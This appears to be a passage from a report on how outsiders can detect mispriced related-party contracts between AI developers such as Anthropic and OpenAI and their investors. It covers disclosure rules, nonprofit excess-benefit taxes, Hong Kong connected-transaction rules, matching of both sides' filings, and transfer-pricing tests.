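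The two accounting standards differ on companies that insiders partly own. IAS 24 doesn't treat two companies as related just because a key manager of one has significant influence over the other. Altman's stake of about 26% in Helion probably gives him influence but not control, so accounts under IAS 24 could leave Helion out. ASC 850 probably covers Helion, because Altman owns part of it and can significantly influence OpenAI. IAS 24 is stricter about future dealings, as it requires companies to disclose their commitments to related parties as well as past payments.

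Under both standards, a company may state that a related-party deal was on arm's-length terms only if it can substantiate the statement. If it makes no such statement, it does not have to show that the terms were arm's-length.

### Changes to Item 404 in 2026

The SEC has proposed changes to Item 404 but had not adopted any by late November 2026. A proposal in May would relax the rules for smaller companies, which would no longer have to look back two years or use a lower dollar threshold, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The proposal would not affect companies the size of Anthropic or SpaceX.

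In November, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) listed Item 404 among the rules it would amend. The proposal is mainly about executive pay and would limit the detailed pay tables to the chief executive and the finance chief. Item 404 relies on the pay rules to determine which salaries and awards companies can leave out of the related-party section. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the existing rules remain in force, and if the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, most companies would first have to comply in 2029.

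SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested raising the $120,000 threshold, according to Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*. A higher threshold would make little difference to contracts worth billions. The alternative, which Haynes Boone's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda Signals Possible Shifts in Executive Compensation Disclosure* quotes as "a more principles-based approach to materiality", could matter much more. A $100 million order from a director's firm would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a company could reasonably call it immaterial even if the director profited greatly.

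### The nonprofit return and the tax on excess benefits

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, must also file Form 990. Schedule L of the form covers loans, grants and business deals with the nonprofit's insiders, along with any excess benefits they received. Schedule R lists related organisations and the nonprofit's dealings with them. The return is public, but a nonprofit can file it more than ten months after the year ends, and nobody has to audit it before publication.

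Schedule L covers the nonprofit's own deals, so a chip order by OpenAI's for-profit company would not normally appear there. Schedule R generally covers organisations that the nonprofit controls, which for a company with shares means holding more than half of the stock by voting power or value. Even if the nonprofit controls the company, Schedule R shows dealings between the two but not the company's purchases from others.

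Section 4958 goes beyond disclosure, because it taxes the insider:

**Excess benefit = value the nonprofit provides − value it receives in return**

The insider must repay the excess and owes a tax of 25% of it. An insider who doesn't repay in time owes a further tax of 200% of the excess. If a nonprofit paid a director $10 million too much, the director would owe the $10 million plus $2.5 million in tax, and another $20 million if they didn't repay in time. Managers who knowingly approve the deal owe a tax of 10% of the excess, capped at $20,000 per deal, which is a weak deterrent when contracts are worth billions.

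The section 4958 tax can apply to a deal made by a for-profit company if the nonprofit controls that company, because Treasury regulations treat a benefit from a controlled company as if the nonprofit had provided it. For a corporation, control means owning more than 50% of the stock "by vote or value". The Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI by value, so it does not have control by that measure. But it alone can appoint the directors, and tax law usually measures voting power by the power to elect them. On that reading, the Foundation holds all the voting power, and section 4958 covers contracts signed by the for-profit company. OpenAI could reply that its other shareholders vote on other matters and that the regulation refers to ownership of stock, not to a right of appointment. I think the first reading is stronger, though the regulation's drafters probably did not have such a structure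 in mind.

The IRS would then have to show that the person who gained is a "disqualified person", meaning someone with substantial influence over the nonprofit. Voting board members always qualify, so Altman does while he sits on the Foundation's board. A company qualifies if disqualified people hold more than 35% of its votes. Altman's estimated 26% of Helion is below that threshold, so an overpriced contract with Helion would not automatically trigger the tax. The IRS would need evidence that Helion was an intermediary, such as an understanding that it would pass the money on to him. An insider with a 34% stake in a supplier could gain $3.4 million from a $10 million overpayment without automatically triggering the tax.

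Microsoft is a harder case because it is not on the Foundation's board. The IRS would have to argue from the facts that Microsoft, as a large shareholder and supplier, had substantial influence over the nonprofit itself. The regulations also exempt a fixed payment under a person's first contract with the nonprofit if the person signed it before having any influence. That exemption might protect the terms of the 2019 deal but not those of later deals.

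Nonprofits can shift the burden of proof to the IRS if they get approval from people without a conflict, rely on data about comparable deals, and record their reasons at the time. Recusal would satisfy only the first condition. An investigator looking into an overpriced OpenAI contract would therefore want any data on comparable deals that the directors saw.

### Hong Kong's connected-transaction rules

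Hong Kong regulates related-party deals themselves as well as their disclosure. Chapter 14A of the exchange's listing rules covers contracts with connected persons, who include directors, chief executives and anyone who can exercise 10% or more of the votes at a general meeting. It also covers their associates, such as a company in which a director controls 30% of the votes.

In Hong Kong, a multi-year supply contract with a connected supplier is a "continuing connected transaction". The company must put it in writing, explain how it sets the price, and fix a maximum amount for each year. The contract should generally last no more than three years. For a longer one, the company must hire an independent financial adviser to explain why the extra time is needed and confirm that it is normal in the business. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs until 2036, so a Hong Kong company would need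 a strong justification for a similar contract with a connected supplier.

The exchange compares each yearly cap with the company's assets, revenue and market value. Below 0.1%, the company is generally exempt. From 0.1% to 5%, it must announce the deal and report on it each year. At 5% or more, it generally also needs an independent adviser's opinion and a vote that excludes shareholders with an interest in the deal. A newly listed company can get a waiver from the announcement and the vote for contracts described in its prospectus.

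Every year the independent directors must confirm that the terms were fair, and the auditor must write to the board. The auditor reports any sign that the deal lacked board approval, departed from the written contract or went over the cap. The letter also covers the company's pricing policies, but only where the company is the seller. If an AI developer bought computing from a shareholder, the auditor would check that the bills matched the contract, but only the independent directors would judge whether the contract price was fair.

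The 10% test has the same weakness as Item 404, because it counts votes. Nonvoting shares like Amazon's would not make their holder a connected person, though the exchange can treat someone as connected in particular cases. Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, came under these rules when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Whether a shareholder's sales of computing to either company need a yearly cap depends on whether the shareholder has 10% of the votes or a tie to someone who does.

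### What exhibits add and what redaction removes

A company that sells shares in the US must also file its important contracts as exhibits. The SEC's rules for these exhibits are broader than Item 404 because they depend mainly on how much the contract matters to the business. Rijo counted 33 exhibits with Anthropic's October filing, including five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease, a bank credit agreement and a donation-matching agreement.

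Exhibits can reveal arrangements that involve no payment, which a search for mispriced contracts would miss. Two of Anthropic's exhibits are irrevocable proxies that let its chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares owned by two charities. These proxies matter for limits on control because they give him more votes than his own shares would. SEC rules count shares that a person can vote as that person's holding, so the ownership table would include these shares, but the exhibits also show that the charities cannot take the votes back. Similarly, a company must name the trustees of a voting trust and outline their powers if the trust holds more than 5% of a voting class, according to FindLaw's *Security ownership of certain beneficial owners and management*.

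Companies can generally leave contracts made in the ordinary course of business out of their exhibits, with exceptions such as contracts the business substantially depends on. Rijo's list of the October exhibits includes no cloud-service contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although the prospectus gives the minimum Anthropic must spend under each. The company first decides what it must file, and SEC staff can challenge that decision.

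Under Item 601(b)(10)(iv), a company can black out information in the contracts it files if the information is not material and the company treats it as private or confidential. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission in advance, though staff can ask for the full text and the company's reasons. Anthropic used this rule to withhold its chip prices, the milestones in its financing agreements, and several conversion prices.

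Like the sellers of data, Anthropic and its suppliers have good reason to keep their prices confidential, because other companies could use them in negotiations. Investors already know the total commitments, which may be enough to judge whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

Disclosure rules that cover only material transactions are not enough to detect a leak of benefits. The $2.8 billion that suppliers would gain from a 1% overcharge on the cloud commitments is less than 0.3% of Anthropic's value, and a lawyer could defensibly call it immaterial to investors. The materiality test protects people deciding whether to buy the shares, but a sum too small to affect their decision much can still be a large benefit to the person who receives it.

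### Auditors and shareholders

Auditors see the unredacted contracts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for auditors of US-listed companies, requires them to look for related parties that the company failed to identify. For related-party deals that must be disclosed in the accounts, auditors must read the underlying documents and check that the company followed its own approval policy. If the company states in its accounts that the terms were at arm's length, the auditor needs evidence for that statement. Otherwise, the auditor must check that the disclosure is complete and accurate but need not decide whether the price was fair.

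Auditors also start from the accounting definition of a related party. If Anthropic concluded that Amazon had no significant influence, its auditor would test that conclusion, and if the auditor agreed, these extra checks would not apply to the cloud contract. A change of auditor can expose a dispute of this kind, because the company must disclose certain disagreements over accounting or disclosure, and the former auditor must write a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. Anthropic's exhibits include such a letter, which the rules require after any change of auditor.

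Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so its shareholders, including those with nonvoting shares, can inspect its books for a proper purpose under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law. Investigating possible wrongdoing is one such purpose, but the shareholder must show some credible basis for the suspicion, which is hard to do when the price is blacked out.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now generally see only a defined list of formal records, including the charter, board minutes, materials given to the board, three years of annual financial statements, and questionnaires on directors' independence. They must describe their purpose in reasonable detail, and the records must relate specifically to it. A court can order more only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the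 records are necessary. This makes it much harder to get emails between executives and a supplier that might show how they settled a price. Shareholders may still be able to get a supply contract if the directors received it for a board meeting.

The same reform narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder, whose deals with the company face closer scrutiny in court. Someone with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the directors now needs at least a third of the voting power and real managerial authority to qualify. Amazon would fall outside this definition however many Class N shares it owned.

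Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue if they think the directors have failed to balance profit against the public purpose. Together, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. The plaintiffs would still need evidence that a supplier's price had harmed that purpose, and might have only the board papers available under section 220.

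## What can be learned by matching both sides' filings?

A contract between two companies that both publish accounts should leave evidence in each company's filings. Comparing that evidence is called counterparty matching. It is useful because disclosure rules often let a developer omit a contract with an investor from its related-party section, while the investor may have its own reasons to publish something about it.

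### How the matching works

1. **List the developer's partners.** The developer's prospectus is the obvious start, but an investigator should also search other companies' filings for the developer's name. Cape Fear Advisors traced some of Anthropic's commitments this way before Anthropic had published a prospectus. It found a financing vehicle that had bought Google's chips, leased them to Anthropic and carried about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion of that, and the details were spread across four other companies' filings.
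2. **Collect each partner's filings for the same period.** US-listed companies file a 10-Q each quarter, a 10-K each year and an 8-K after important events. Their quarters don't always line up. Nvidia's ends in late October, so the 10-Q it had to file by December 4 covers a period before it bought Anthropic shares in November.
3. **Pair the entries.** Names make this easy. Without them, an investigator can use amounts. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company", which is the sum that Google had offered Anthropic.
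4. **Ask why an entry is missing or differs.** Timing is the usual innocent reason.

Suppose a developer records $5.0 billion of payments to a cloud company in one year, and the cloud company records $4.2 billion of sales to the developer. If the developer paid $600 million in advance for next year's computing, the cloud company would book that money as unearned revenue, not as sales. That would leave $200 million of the $800 million gap for the investigator to ask about. Prepayments can be large. Amazon held $25.0 billion of unearned revenue at the end of 2025, mostly from cloud customers and Prime members (Amazon, 2026).

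Totals for the same deal can also differ because they were reported on different dates. In April, the press reported that Google had committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion paid immediately. Rijo describes $30 billion tied to revenue targets, and Alphabet later reported $20.0 billion. All three figures could be right, because each payment reduces the remaining commitment.

Sometimes the two sides describe the same term differently. Amazon's financing facility for Anthropic becomes available in steps as the companies reach capacity milestones. In Amazon's 10-Q, these are milestones for Amazon's own deliveries of computing. A late data centre would therefore delay Anthropic's financing as well as its computing, and Anthropic could not gain access to the money just by ordering more computing.

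### The 18 ties between Anthropic and its partners

In November 2026 Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the SEC that year. It counted each relationship separately, so Google's shareholding and its cloud contract were two ties.

| Who named the tie | Ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
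| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave, an unnamed lessor's warrant |

One side or the other named 12 of the 14 ties that didn't fully match, so the low number of full matches doesn't mean that companies concealed them. CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced its deal in a press release, but it counts as "neither" because the comparison covered only formal filings. The one unknown partner is a lessor whose warrant Anthropic valued at $1,128 million. An investigator could look for it by searching for companies that had issued a warrant of about that value to a customer.

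The number of full matches also depends on the time window. Nvidia named Anthropic in a 10-Q in November 2025, so starting the search two months earlier would have raised the number from four to five.

Partners were less open in their regular reports than in documents about a particular event. Broadcom named Anthropic in an 8-K in April but wrote "our customer" in its 10-Q. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus and then called it "Customer B". Of the four partners in the first row, only Amazon named Anthropic in its latest regular report, though Nscale, a data-centre company, had not yet filed one. Someone who read only quarterly reports would miss most of the matches.

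### Does size decide who gets named?

Cape Fear Advisors divided the yearly value of each supply commitment by the supplier's annual revenue. Nscale's was about 23 times its revenue, SpaceX's 63%, and Akamai's and Broadcom's 39% each. All four named Anthropic somewhere in their 2026 filings. Alphabet (4.1%) and Microsoft (2.1%) did not.

Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic* gives the same $11.6 billion over seven years, or about $1.66 billion a year. If that is 39% of Akamai's annual revenue, the total is a little over $4.2 billion, which is about right for Akamai. The commitment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year. If that is 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue, the total is about $400 billion, which is also right. The Akamai contract mattered to the company's investors too. KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic* reports that Akamai's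 shares jumped 22% after the announcement, which included a warrant for up to 5% of the company.

Anthropic does not mention Akamai, which fits the same pattern. The $11.6 billion contract is huge for Akamai but only about 1.3% of the $895.4 billion of commitments that Anthropic reported in November.

The evidence for a size rule is thin. It rests on seven companies, none of which falls between 4.1% and 39%, so we can't tell where a threshold might lie. Amazon breaks the pattern by naming Anthropic at 1.5% of revenue. The ranking also depends on which revenue figure is used. Amazon (2026) put its cloud division's annualised sales at $184 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic's minimum spending of $11.0 billion a year is about 6% of that. Alphabet's and Microsoft's percentages would also rise if measured against cloud sales alone.

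If the pattern is real, it makes governance limits harder to check. The investors with the largest stakes in AI developers are mostly giant companies, and such a company can treat even a $121 billion contract as too small to require naming the other party. Anthropic's side of that contract is public because Anthropic sold shares. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so a contract between OpenAI and a giant investor might not be named in either company's filings.

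### Two values for the same notes

Matching can also reveal holdings that both sides report but value differently. Amazon owned all of Anthropic's outstanding convertible notes on September 30, 2026, and both companies had to report their value on that date. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the accounts, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion, a difference of $15.7 billion.

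The notes could convert into about 1.84 billion shares, so each value implies a share price:

**Implied price per share = value of the notes ÷ shares they convert into**

| Basis | Value of the notes | Implied price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Last private funding round, May and June | $108.4 billion | $58.90 |
| Anthropic's accounts, September 30 | $130.5 billion | $70.91 |
| Amazon's accounts, September 30 | $146.2 billion | $79.44 |
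| Public offering, November | $152.8 billion | $83.00 |

The two companies value the notes from different positions, and the value of a debt depends on the borrower's credit. Cape Fear Advisors suggests that these factors make some gap natural, but neither explains much of the gap. US accounting rules generally require a borrower to value such a debt as an investor holding it would, so the two figures should be close. Credit risk mainly affects the original loan, since the rest of the value comes from the right to take shares. The loan was $6.2 billion, so even writing it down to zero would explain less than half of the gap.

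Differences in judgment are a better explanation for the gap. The notes had no market price in September, so both companies had to estimate one. Amazon lists the inputs it used for earlier valuations, which include recent share sales, the likely timing of a listing, "anticipated securities offerings" and a discount because the notes are hard to sell. If the companies had agreed on everything else, a discount about 11% deeper on Anthropic's side would have produced the gap. Different estimates of the offering price could also have produced it.

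The gap may have existed for some time. Amazon valued the notes at $45.8 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's figure for that date can be estimated from its September figure of $130.5 billion by subtracting the $94.3 billion charge it recorded over those nine months for the notes' rising value, then adding back about $5 billion of notes that Amazon converted in the first quarter. The result is roughly $41 billion, about $5 billion below Amazon's figure. The gap would then have been about 11% of Anthropic's figure in December and 12% in September, which suggests a steady difference in method. But the December gap would disappear if as little as 5% of the charge came from something other than the notes.

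Anthropic had some reason to prefer a low value. It counts each rise in the notes' value as a loss, so using Amazon's figure would have added up to $15.7 billion to its reported losses shortly before it sold shares. A high value did not raise Amazon's net income, which excludes gains on the notes until they convert. Neither company received or paid any cash because of the difference, and the offering price proved higher than both estimates.

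Cape Fear Advisors points out that each company can now check the remaining notes against a listed share price every quarter, so most of the gap should close in the accounts for December 31. If 12% remained, the companies would have to disagree about something other than the share price, such as the cost to Amazon of waiting for room under its ownership cap.

If a profit cap applied, the choice of valuation could determine whether an investor had exceeded it. Amazon's return on the $6.2 billion was nearly 24 times its investment under its own valuation and 21 times under Anthropic's. With a cap of 22 times, Amazon would be over the limit in its own accounts and under it in Anthropic's.

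Amazon's accounts contain a second mismatch. Amazon valued its preferred shares in Anthropic at $92.5 billion, or about $56.40 a share, but valued the notes at $79.44 a share. It revalues the notes every quarter, while its value for the preferred shares was still based on the last observable price, from the funding round in May and June.

Amazon's other reports support the $92.5 billion figure. Amazon held $32.0 billion of preferred shares at the end of March and bought $10 billion more in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes. The remaining amount, about $50.5 billion, would have to come from gains. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income, primarily from Anthropic.

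### Working out OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts

An investor's accounts can also show how a private company is doing. Under the equity method, the usual one for an investor with significant influence, the investor records its share of the company's profit or loss, so an outsider can reverse the calculation:

**Private company's loss ≈ investor's recorded loss ÷ investor's share**

Microsoft uses the equity method to account for its stake in OpenAI. In October 2025 it reported that losses from OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter ending September 30. Its stake was about 27% after OpenAI's latest funding rounds, and $3.1 billion divided by 27% gives a quarterly loss of about $11.5 billion at OpenAI.

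That figure is only a first estimate. The $3.1 billion is Microsoft's loss after its tax saving, which OpenAI's reported loss doesn't reflect. At the 21% US federal rate, Microsoft's loss before tax would have been about $3.9 billion. Microsoft's share is also uncertain, because the 32.5% stake it stated excludes the effect of the latest funding rounds.

| Microsoft's recorded loss | If its share was 27% | If its share was 32.5% |
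|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, after tax | $11.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $3.9 billion, before tax | $14.5 billion | $12.1 billion |

The second row is the better guide, so OpenAI probably lost between $12 billion and $15 billion if Microsoft recorded losses in proportion to its stake. But Microsoft may instead have recorded nearly half of the losses, in line with its share of profits under the 2023 terms, in which case OpenAI's loss would have been about $8 billion.

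Microsoft's accounts could also understate OpenAI's loss. An investor usually stops recording losses once they have used up the value of its investment, unless it has promised more money. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion in total, so its accounts would omit part of the loss if it had reached that limit during the quarter.

The leaked OpenAI accounts offer a rough check on the inferred quarterly loss of $12 billion. That is more than half of the $20.9 billion operating loss for 2025 but only a fifth of the $60.4 billion net loss, which included large charges on investors' convertible claims. The inferred figure therefore probably includes some of those charges and is a poor measure of how much cash OpenAI was spending.

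The method failed in the next quarter. Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had increased its net income by $7.6 billion in the last three months of 2025, mainly because of an accounting gain from the recapitalisation. Dividing that by 27% would suggest that OpenAI made a $28 billion profit, in a year when it lost money heavily. Microsoft also published adjusted earnings that excluded OpenAI, so outsiders could see the investment's total effect, but they needed to separate the one-off gain from Microsoft's share of the losses before using the formula.

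Amazon's accounts reveal less about Anthropic's results, because Amazon has not used the equity method for its stake, but they do give clues about the stake's size. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reported June estimates that Amazon's holding was worth $135 billion to $160 billion at Anthropic's latest valuation. The final prospectus later showed that Amazon's shares and notes together represented about 3.48 billion shares, worth about $205 billion at the same valuation. The estimates were too low, probably because Amazon had not disclosed the price at which its notes would convert. Nolan's figure for Google, roughly 14%, was close to the prospectus's 13.4%. Google held ordinary equity, and court documents had already revealed the percentage.

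### What matching cannot show

Both sides' filings can agree even when a contract is overpriced. In the earlier GPU example, the developer would record a cost of $2.4 billion and the investor would record sales of $2.4 billion, although the computing was worth only $2.0 billion. Matching can reveal a contract that one side left out or recorded differently, but not a bad price that both sides recorded honestly.

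Matched filings usually don't reveal unit prices. The public knows that Anthropic will pay Akamai $11.6 billion over seven years, but not how much computing it will get. Sometimes one side discloses a quantity, as when TeraWulf, a data-centre company, reported a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky. Cape Fear Advisors included that lease in its trace of Anthropic's commitments. If the rent were also public, an outsider could calculate a price per megawatt and compare it with other landlords' leases.

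Terms that one company redacts rarely appear in its partner's filing, because the partner can withhold them under the same SEC rule. Checking whether both companies filed the contract is still worthwhile, since they may have redacted different lines.

The gap is larger for private partners. Helion and Retro Biosciences, two companies in which Sam Altman has invested, do not publish accounts like those of a listed company. Neither does OpenAI, so an investigator has no filing from either side of their contracts. For OpenAI's deals with listed investors, usually only the investor's filings are available. Amazon reported that in the first quarter of 2026 it bought $15.0 billion of OpenAI's preferred shares and agreed to buy $35.0 billion more, at the latest when OpenAI lists its shares or meets certain milestones. In the same quarter, the two companies announced that OpenAI would add $100.0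 billion over eight years to an existing $38.0 billion cloud commitment. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders have only Amazon's account of the share purchases and the cloud commitment.

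## How does a transfer-pricing audit test a price?

A contract can appear at the same amount in both companies' accounts and still be overpriced. Tax authorities have long tested prices, because a multinational company can cut its tax bill by mispricing deals between its own subsidiaries. Suppose its profits are taxed at 21% in one country and 15% in another. If the subsidiary in the low-tax country overcharges the other by $100 million, the group pays $21 million less tax in the first country and $15 million more in the second, saving $6 million.

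Transfer pricing refers both to how companies under common control set the prices they charge each other and to the tax rules that test those prices. Many countries base their rules on guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. The guidelines use the arm's-length principle, which OECD (2022) describes as the international consensus on valuing cross-border deals between associated companies. Governments want to stop companies from artificially shifting profits abroad, and companies want to avoid two countries taxing the same profit.

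Section 482 of the US tax code, *Allocation of income and deductions among taxpayers*, lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) move income and deductions between businesses "owned or controlled directly or indirectly by the same interests". Under the regulations of the same title in the eCFR, the IRS can correct a price that is wrong by accident, so it does not have to show that anyone meant to avoid tax. It judges the result instead of the procedure that produced it. The same approach would suit an audit of a governance limit, because an investor gains as much from an accidental overcharge as from a deliberate one.

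### Mapping the work and the risks

The auditor first records what each company does, which assets it uses and which risks it bears. A company that does more or bears more risk should usually earn more, so a price is hard to judge without this record.

For a compute contract, the auditor would want to know who buys the chips, who pays for idle machines and who loses money when newer chips make the old ones obsolete. If a minimum-spend commitment protects the supplier from the cost of idle machines, the supplier should charge a lower price.

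The auditor also checks whether the companies behave as their contract says. In one example in the US regulations, a contract makes a foreign manufacturer responsible for product defects, but its US subsidiary pays the claims. The IRS then treats the subsidiary as bearing the risk. If a cloud company never charged a developer for buying less than its agreed minimum, the auditor would treat the cloud company as bearing the risk of idle machines, and a higher price might be fair.

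Large AI partnerships are hard to map because one company can have several roles. Bloomberg Government's *How Will Generative AI Affect Value Chains and Transfer Pricing?* separates model developers, large cloud companies, and businesses that build applications on existing models, but notes that cloud companies may also develop their own models. Microsoft does all three, so the auditor would need to work out which role each payment was for.

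### Choosing a method

The OECD guidelines describe five main methods. The US rules use similar ones under slightly different names.

| Method | What the auditor does | Where it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable price | Compares the price with what independent parties pay for the same thing | Compute, and data that the seller also licenses to outsiders |
| Resale price | Takes the price outside customers pay and subtracts an independent reseller's margin | A cloud company reselling a developer's model |
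| Cost plus | Adds an independent supplier's mark-up to the seller's costs | Routine data-centre services and data labelling |
| Net margin | Compares one side's operating profit with that of similar independent companies | A supplier without unique technology |
| Profit split | Divides the combined profit according to what each side contributes | A model licence where both sides add unique technology |

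In the US, the auditor must use whichever method gives the most reliable answer. Reliability depends mainly on how similar the comparables are and how good the data is.

The comparable-price method is the natural choice for compute, because suppliers rent the same chips to many customers. Auditors can check the result with the cost-plus method. If a GPU-hour costs the supplier $1.60 and independent data-centre companies add 25%, the price should be $2.00. This check can mislead during a chip shortage, when unrelated buyers also pay far more than cost plus the usual mark-up.

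The resale method works best when the reseller adds little to the product. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to a developer's model, and independent resellers keep 20% of such sales. The developer should then receive $80. If it receives $70, the cloud company has kept $10 more than an independent reseller would.

A net-margin test examines the profit of only one side of a transaction. According to the eCFR, the auditor usually picks the simpler company, one without valuable intangible property or unique assets, because comparable independent companies are easier to find. A firm that only houses and runs a developer's machines could be tested this way. Google would be a poor choice because it designs its own AI chips.

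For a dataset, the auditor would look first for licences the seller had granted to outsiders for the same material. The cost-plus method can work for labelling, where the buyer is mostly paying for people's time.

### Finding and adjusting comparables

A comparable is a deal between independent parties that is similar enough to the audited deal to show the arm's-length price. The auditor compares what each side does, the contract terms, the risks, the economic conditions, and the goods or services.

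The US regulations normally exclude from the comparison sales outside the ordinary course of business, such as a bankrupt company clearing its stock, and sales made largely to justify the controlled price. For example, a cloud company could not defend charging its own developer $2.40 an hour for computing by selling a little to a stranger at that price.

Auditors then adjust for differences they can measure. In the GPU example, one independent buyer might have paid $2.00 an hour, one year in advance. At 5% interest, that equals $2.10 paid at the time of use. Another might have paid $2.50 an hour for a contract it could leave at short notice. If the right to leave was worth 20 cents an hour, the adjusted price is $2.30.

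Differences in volume are harder to adjust for. In one example in the regulations, a manufacturer sells a product for $100, with 2% off orders of 20 units and 5% off orders of 100. For a related buyer ordering 60, halfway between the two, an auditor can reasonably infer a 3.5% discount. For 1,000 units, the auditor cannot extend the pattern and needs a proper economic analysis.

OpenAI and Anthropic are like the 1,000-unit buyer, because very few customers order computing on their scale. Other AI developers are the closest match, but many of them also buy from their own shareholders. Anthropic's Azure contract, for example, would be an imperfect test of OpenAI's, because Microsoft owns shares in both companies.

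### Setting a range and correcting the price

Suppose the auditor finds five comparables for the GPU contract, with adjusted prices of $1.80, $1.90, $2.00, $2.10 and $2.30. If the deals probably still differ in ways the auditor can't see or measure, US rules normally allow only prices from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

The 25th percentile is the lowest result with at least a quarter of all results at or below it. Two of the five prices, or 40%, are at or below $1.90, while only one, or 20%, is at or below $1.80. The range therefore starts at $1.90. By the same reasoning it ends at $2.10. The developer paid its investor $2.40, which is outside the range, so the auditor would normally move the price to the median, $2.00:

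**Correction = (price paid − median) × quantity = ($2.40 − $2.00) × 1 billion = $400 million a year**

If the auditor could identify and remove every important difference, the whole range from $1.80 to $2.30 would count, and the correction would normally be to the average. The choice of comparables matters too:

| Comparables | Accepted range | Corrected price | Yearly correction |
|---|---|---|---|
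| All five, some differences remaining | $1.90 to $2.10 | $2.00 (median) | $400 million |
| All five, fully adjusted | $1.80 to $2.30 | $2.02 (average) | $380 million |
| Without the $1.80 deal, some differences remaining | $1.95 to $2.20 | $2.05 (median) | $350 million |

Under all three versions, the developer overpaid, but the size of the overpayment differs by up to $50 million a year. A regulator that wanted to count the benefit towards a profit cap would need a rule for choosing which version to use.

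An investor can also benefit from a price within the range without failing the test. A price of $2.10 passes the first version of the test, although it is 10 cents above the median and worth an extra $100 million a year to the investor. A price of $2.11 fails, and the auditor would cut it by 11 cents to the median. Tax authorities accept this because they cannot find the exact arm's-length price. An investor that charged $2.10 for five years would collect $500 million more than at the median, without any correction.

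Auditors may also have to offset one mispriced deal against another that errs in the opposite direction. In another example in the regulations, a parent company charges its subsidiary $125,000 for construction work worth $100,000, but lets it use a machine for free that would normally rent for $25,000. The two errors cancel out if the company proves the amounts and tells the IRS in time. The rule applies only to deals between the same companies in the same tax year. If a cloud company overpaid for a developer's shares in one year and recovered the money through ten years of computing bills, the rule would not cover most of the overcharge.

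### Why a licence to a frontier model is harder to price

Comparing a price with those in similar deals can work well for ordinary technology. In an example from eCFR's *Methods to determine taxable income*, a US subsidiary pays its foreign parent 3% of sales for the right to make a heat exchanger. The IRS finds 40 potentially similar licences in company filings and narrows them to 15. The middle range of their royalty rates is 1.25% to 2.5%, so the IRS cuts the subsidiary's royalty to the median, 2%.

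That works partly because none of the licensed components accounts for much of the final product's value. A licence counts as comparable only if the technology is used for similar products and has similar profit potential, preferably measured by forecasting the profits and converting them to today's money. The same regulations describe a company that licenses a new migraine drug to its European subsidiary on almost the same terms it had given an unrelated company for an older migraine drug. The older licence is not a valid comparable because the new drug has no significant side effects and is therefore expected to make far more money.

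A licence to a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, resembles the new drug. The public prices for using such a model over the internet are also a weak guide to pricing a deal like Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which has covered models and confidential research methods. Few independent buyers have received similar rights, and a model a few months ahead of its rivals may earn much more.

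When no comparable deals exist, an auditor can look at what the developer gave up. In the regulations' example, a company licenses a process for making industrial glue to its subsidiary for $100 a ton, and the subsidiary sells the glue for $550 a ton. The company could have supplied the same market itself for $300 a ton, including a normal profit, so it gave up $250 a ton by licensing. The IRS concludes that $100 is too low. According to the legislative notes in the U.S. Code, Congress gave this approach more weight in 2017 by telling the IRS to value such transfers by their realistic alternatives, or together with related deals, when that is most reliable.

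An AI developer's alternatives are less certain. Suppose an investor sells an AI assistant for $30 a month and pays the developer $4 of it. If the developer could sell the same assistant itself at the same price for a cost of $18, including a normal profit, it is giving up $12 to receive $4. But if it lacks the investor's sales staff and existing customers, selling the assistant might cost it $27. It would then be giving up only $3, and the $4 royalty would be generous.

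The auditor could instead split the profit according to what each party contributed. If the assistant makes $1 billion a year after paying for routine work, and the developer's contribution is worth half, the developer should receive $500 million. Each 10-percentage-point difference in the estimate of the developer's share changes that amount by $100 million.

Many tax authorities weigh contributions by asking who developed, enhanced, maintained, protected and exploited the technology, a test known as DEMPE. KPMG (2026) reports that the US has not formally adopted it, but that the IRS increasingly applies similar principles. Under this test, a company that only held a model's copyright would earn less than one whose engineers trained and improved the model.

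### Using later profits to check an earlier price

A company that licenses technology to its own subsidiary can cheat by forecasting low profits and setting a low royalty. In 1986, Congress therefore required the income from such a licence to be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible". The IRS can use the technology's later profits to revisit the royalty, even if it accepted that royalty in an earlier year.

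The regulations protect companies whose forecasts were reasonable. If the licence was fairly priced at the start and meets some other conditions, the IRS leaves it alone as long as total profits so far are between 80% and 120% of the forecast:

**Profit ratio = total actual profits ÷ total forecast profits**

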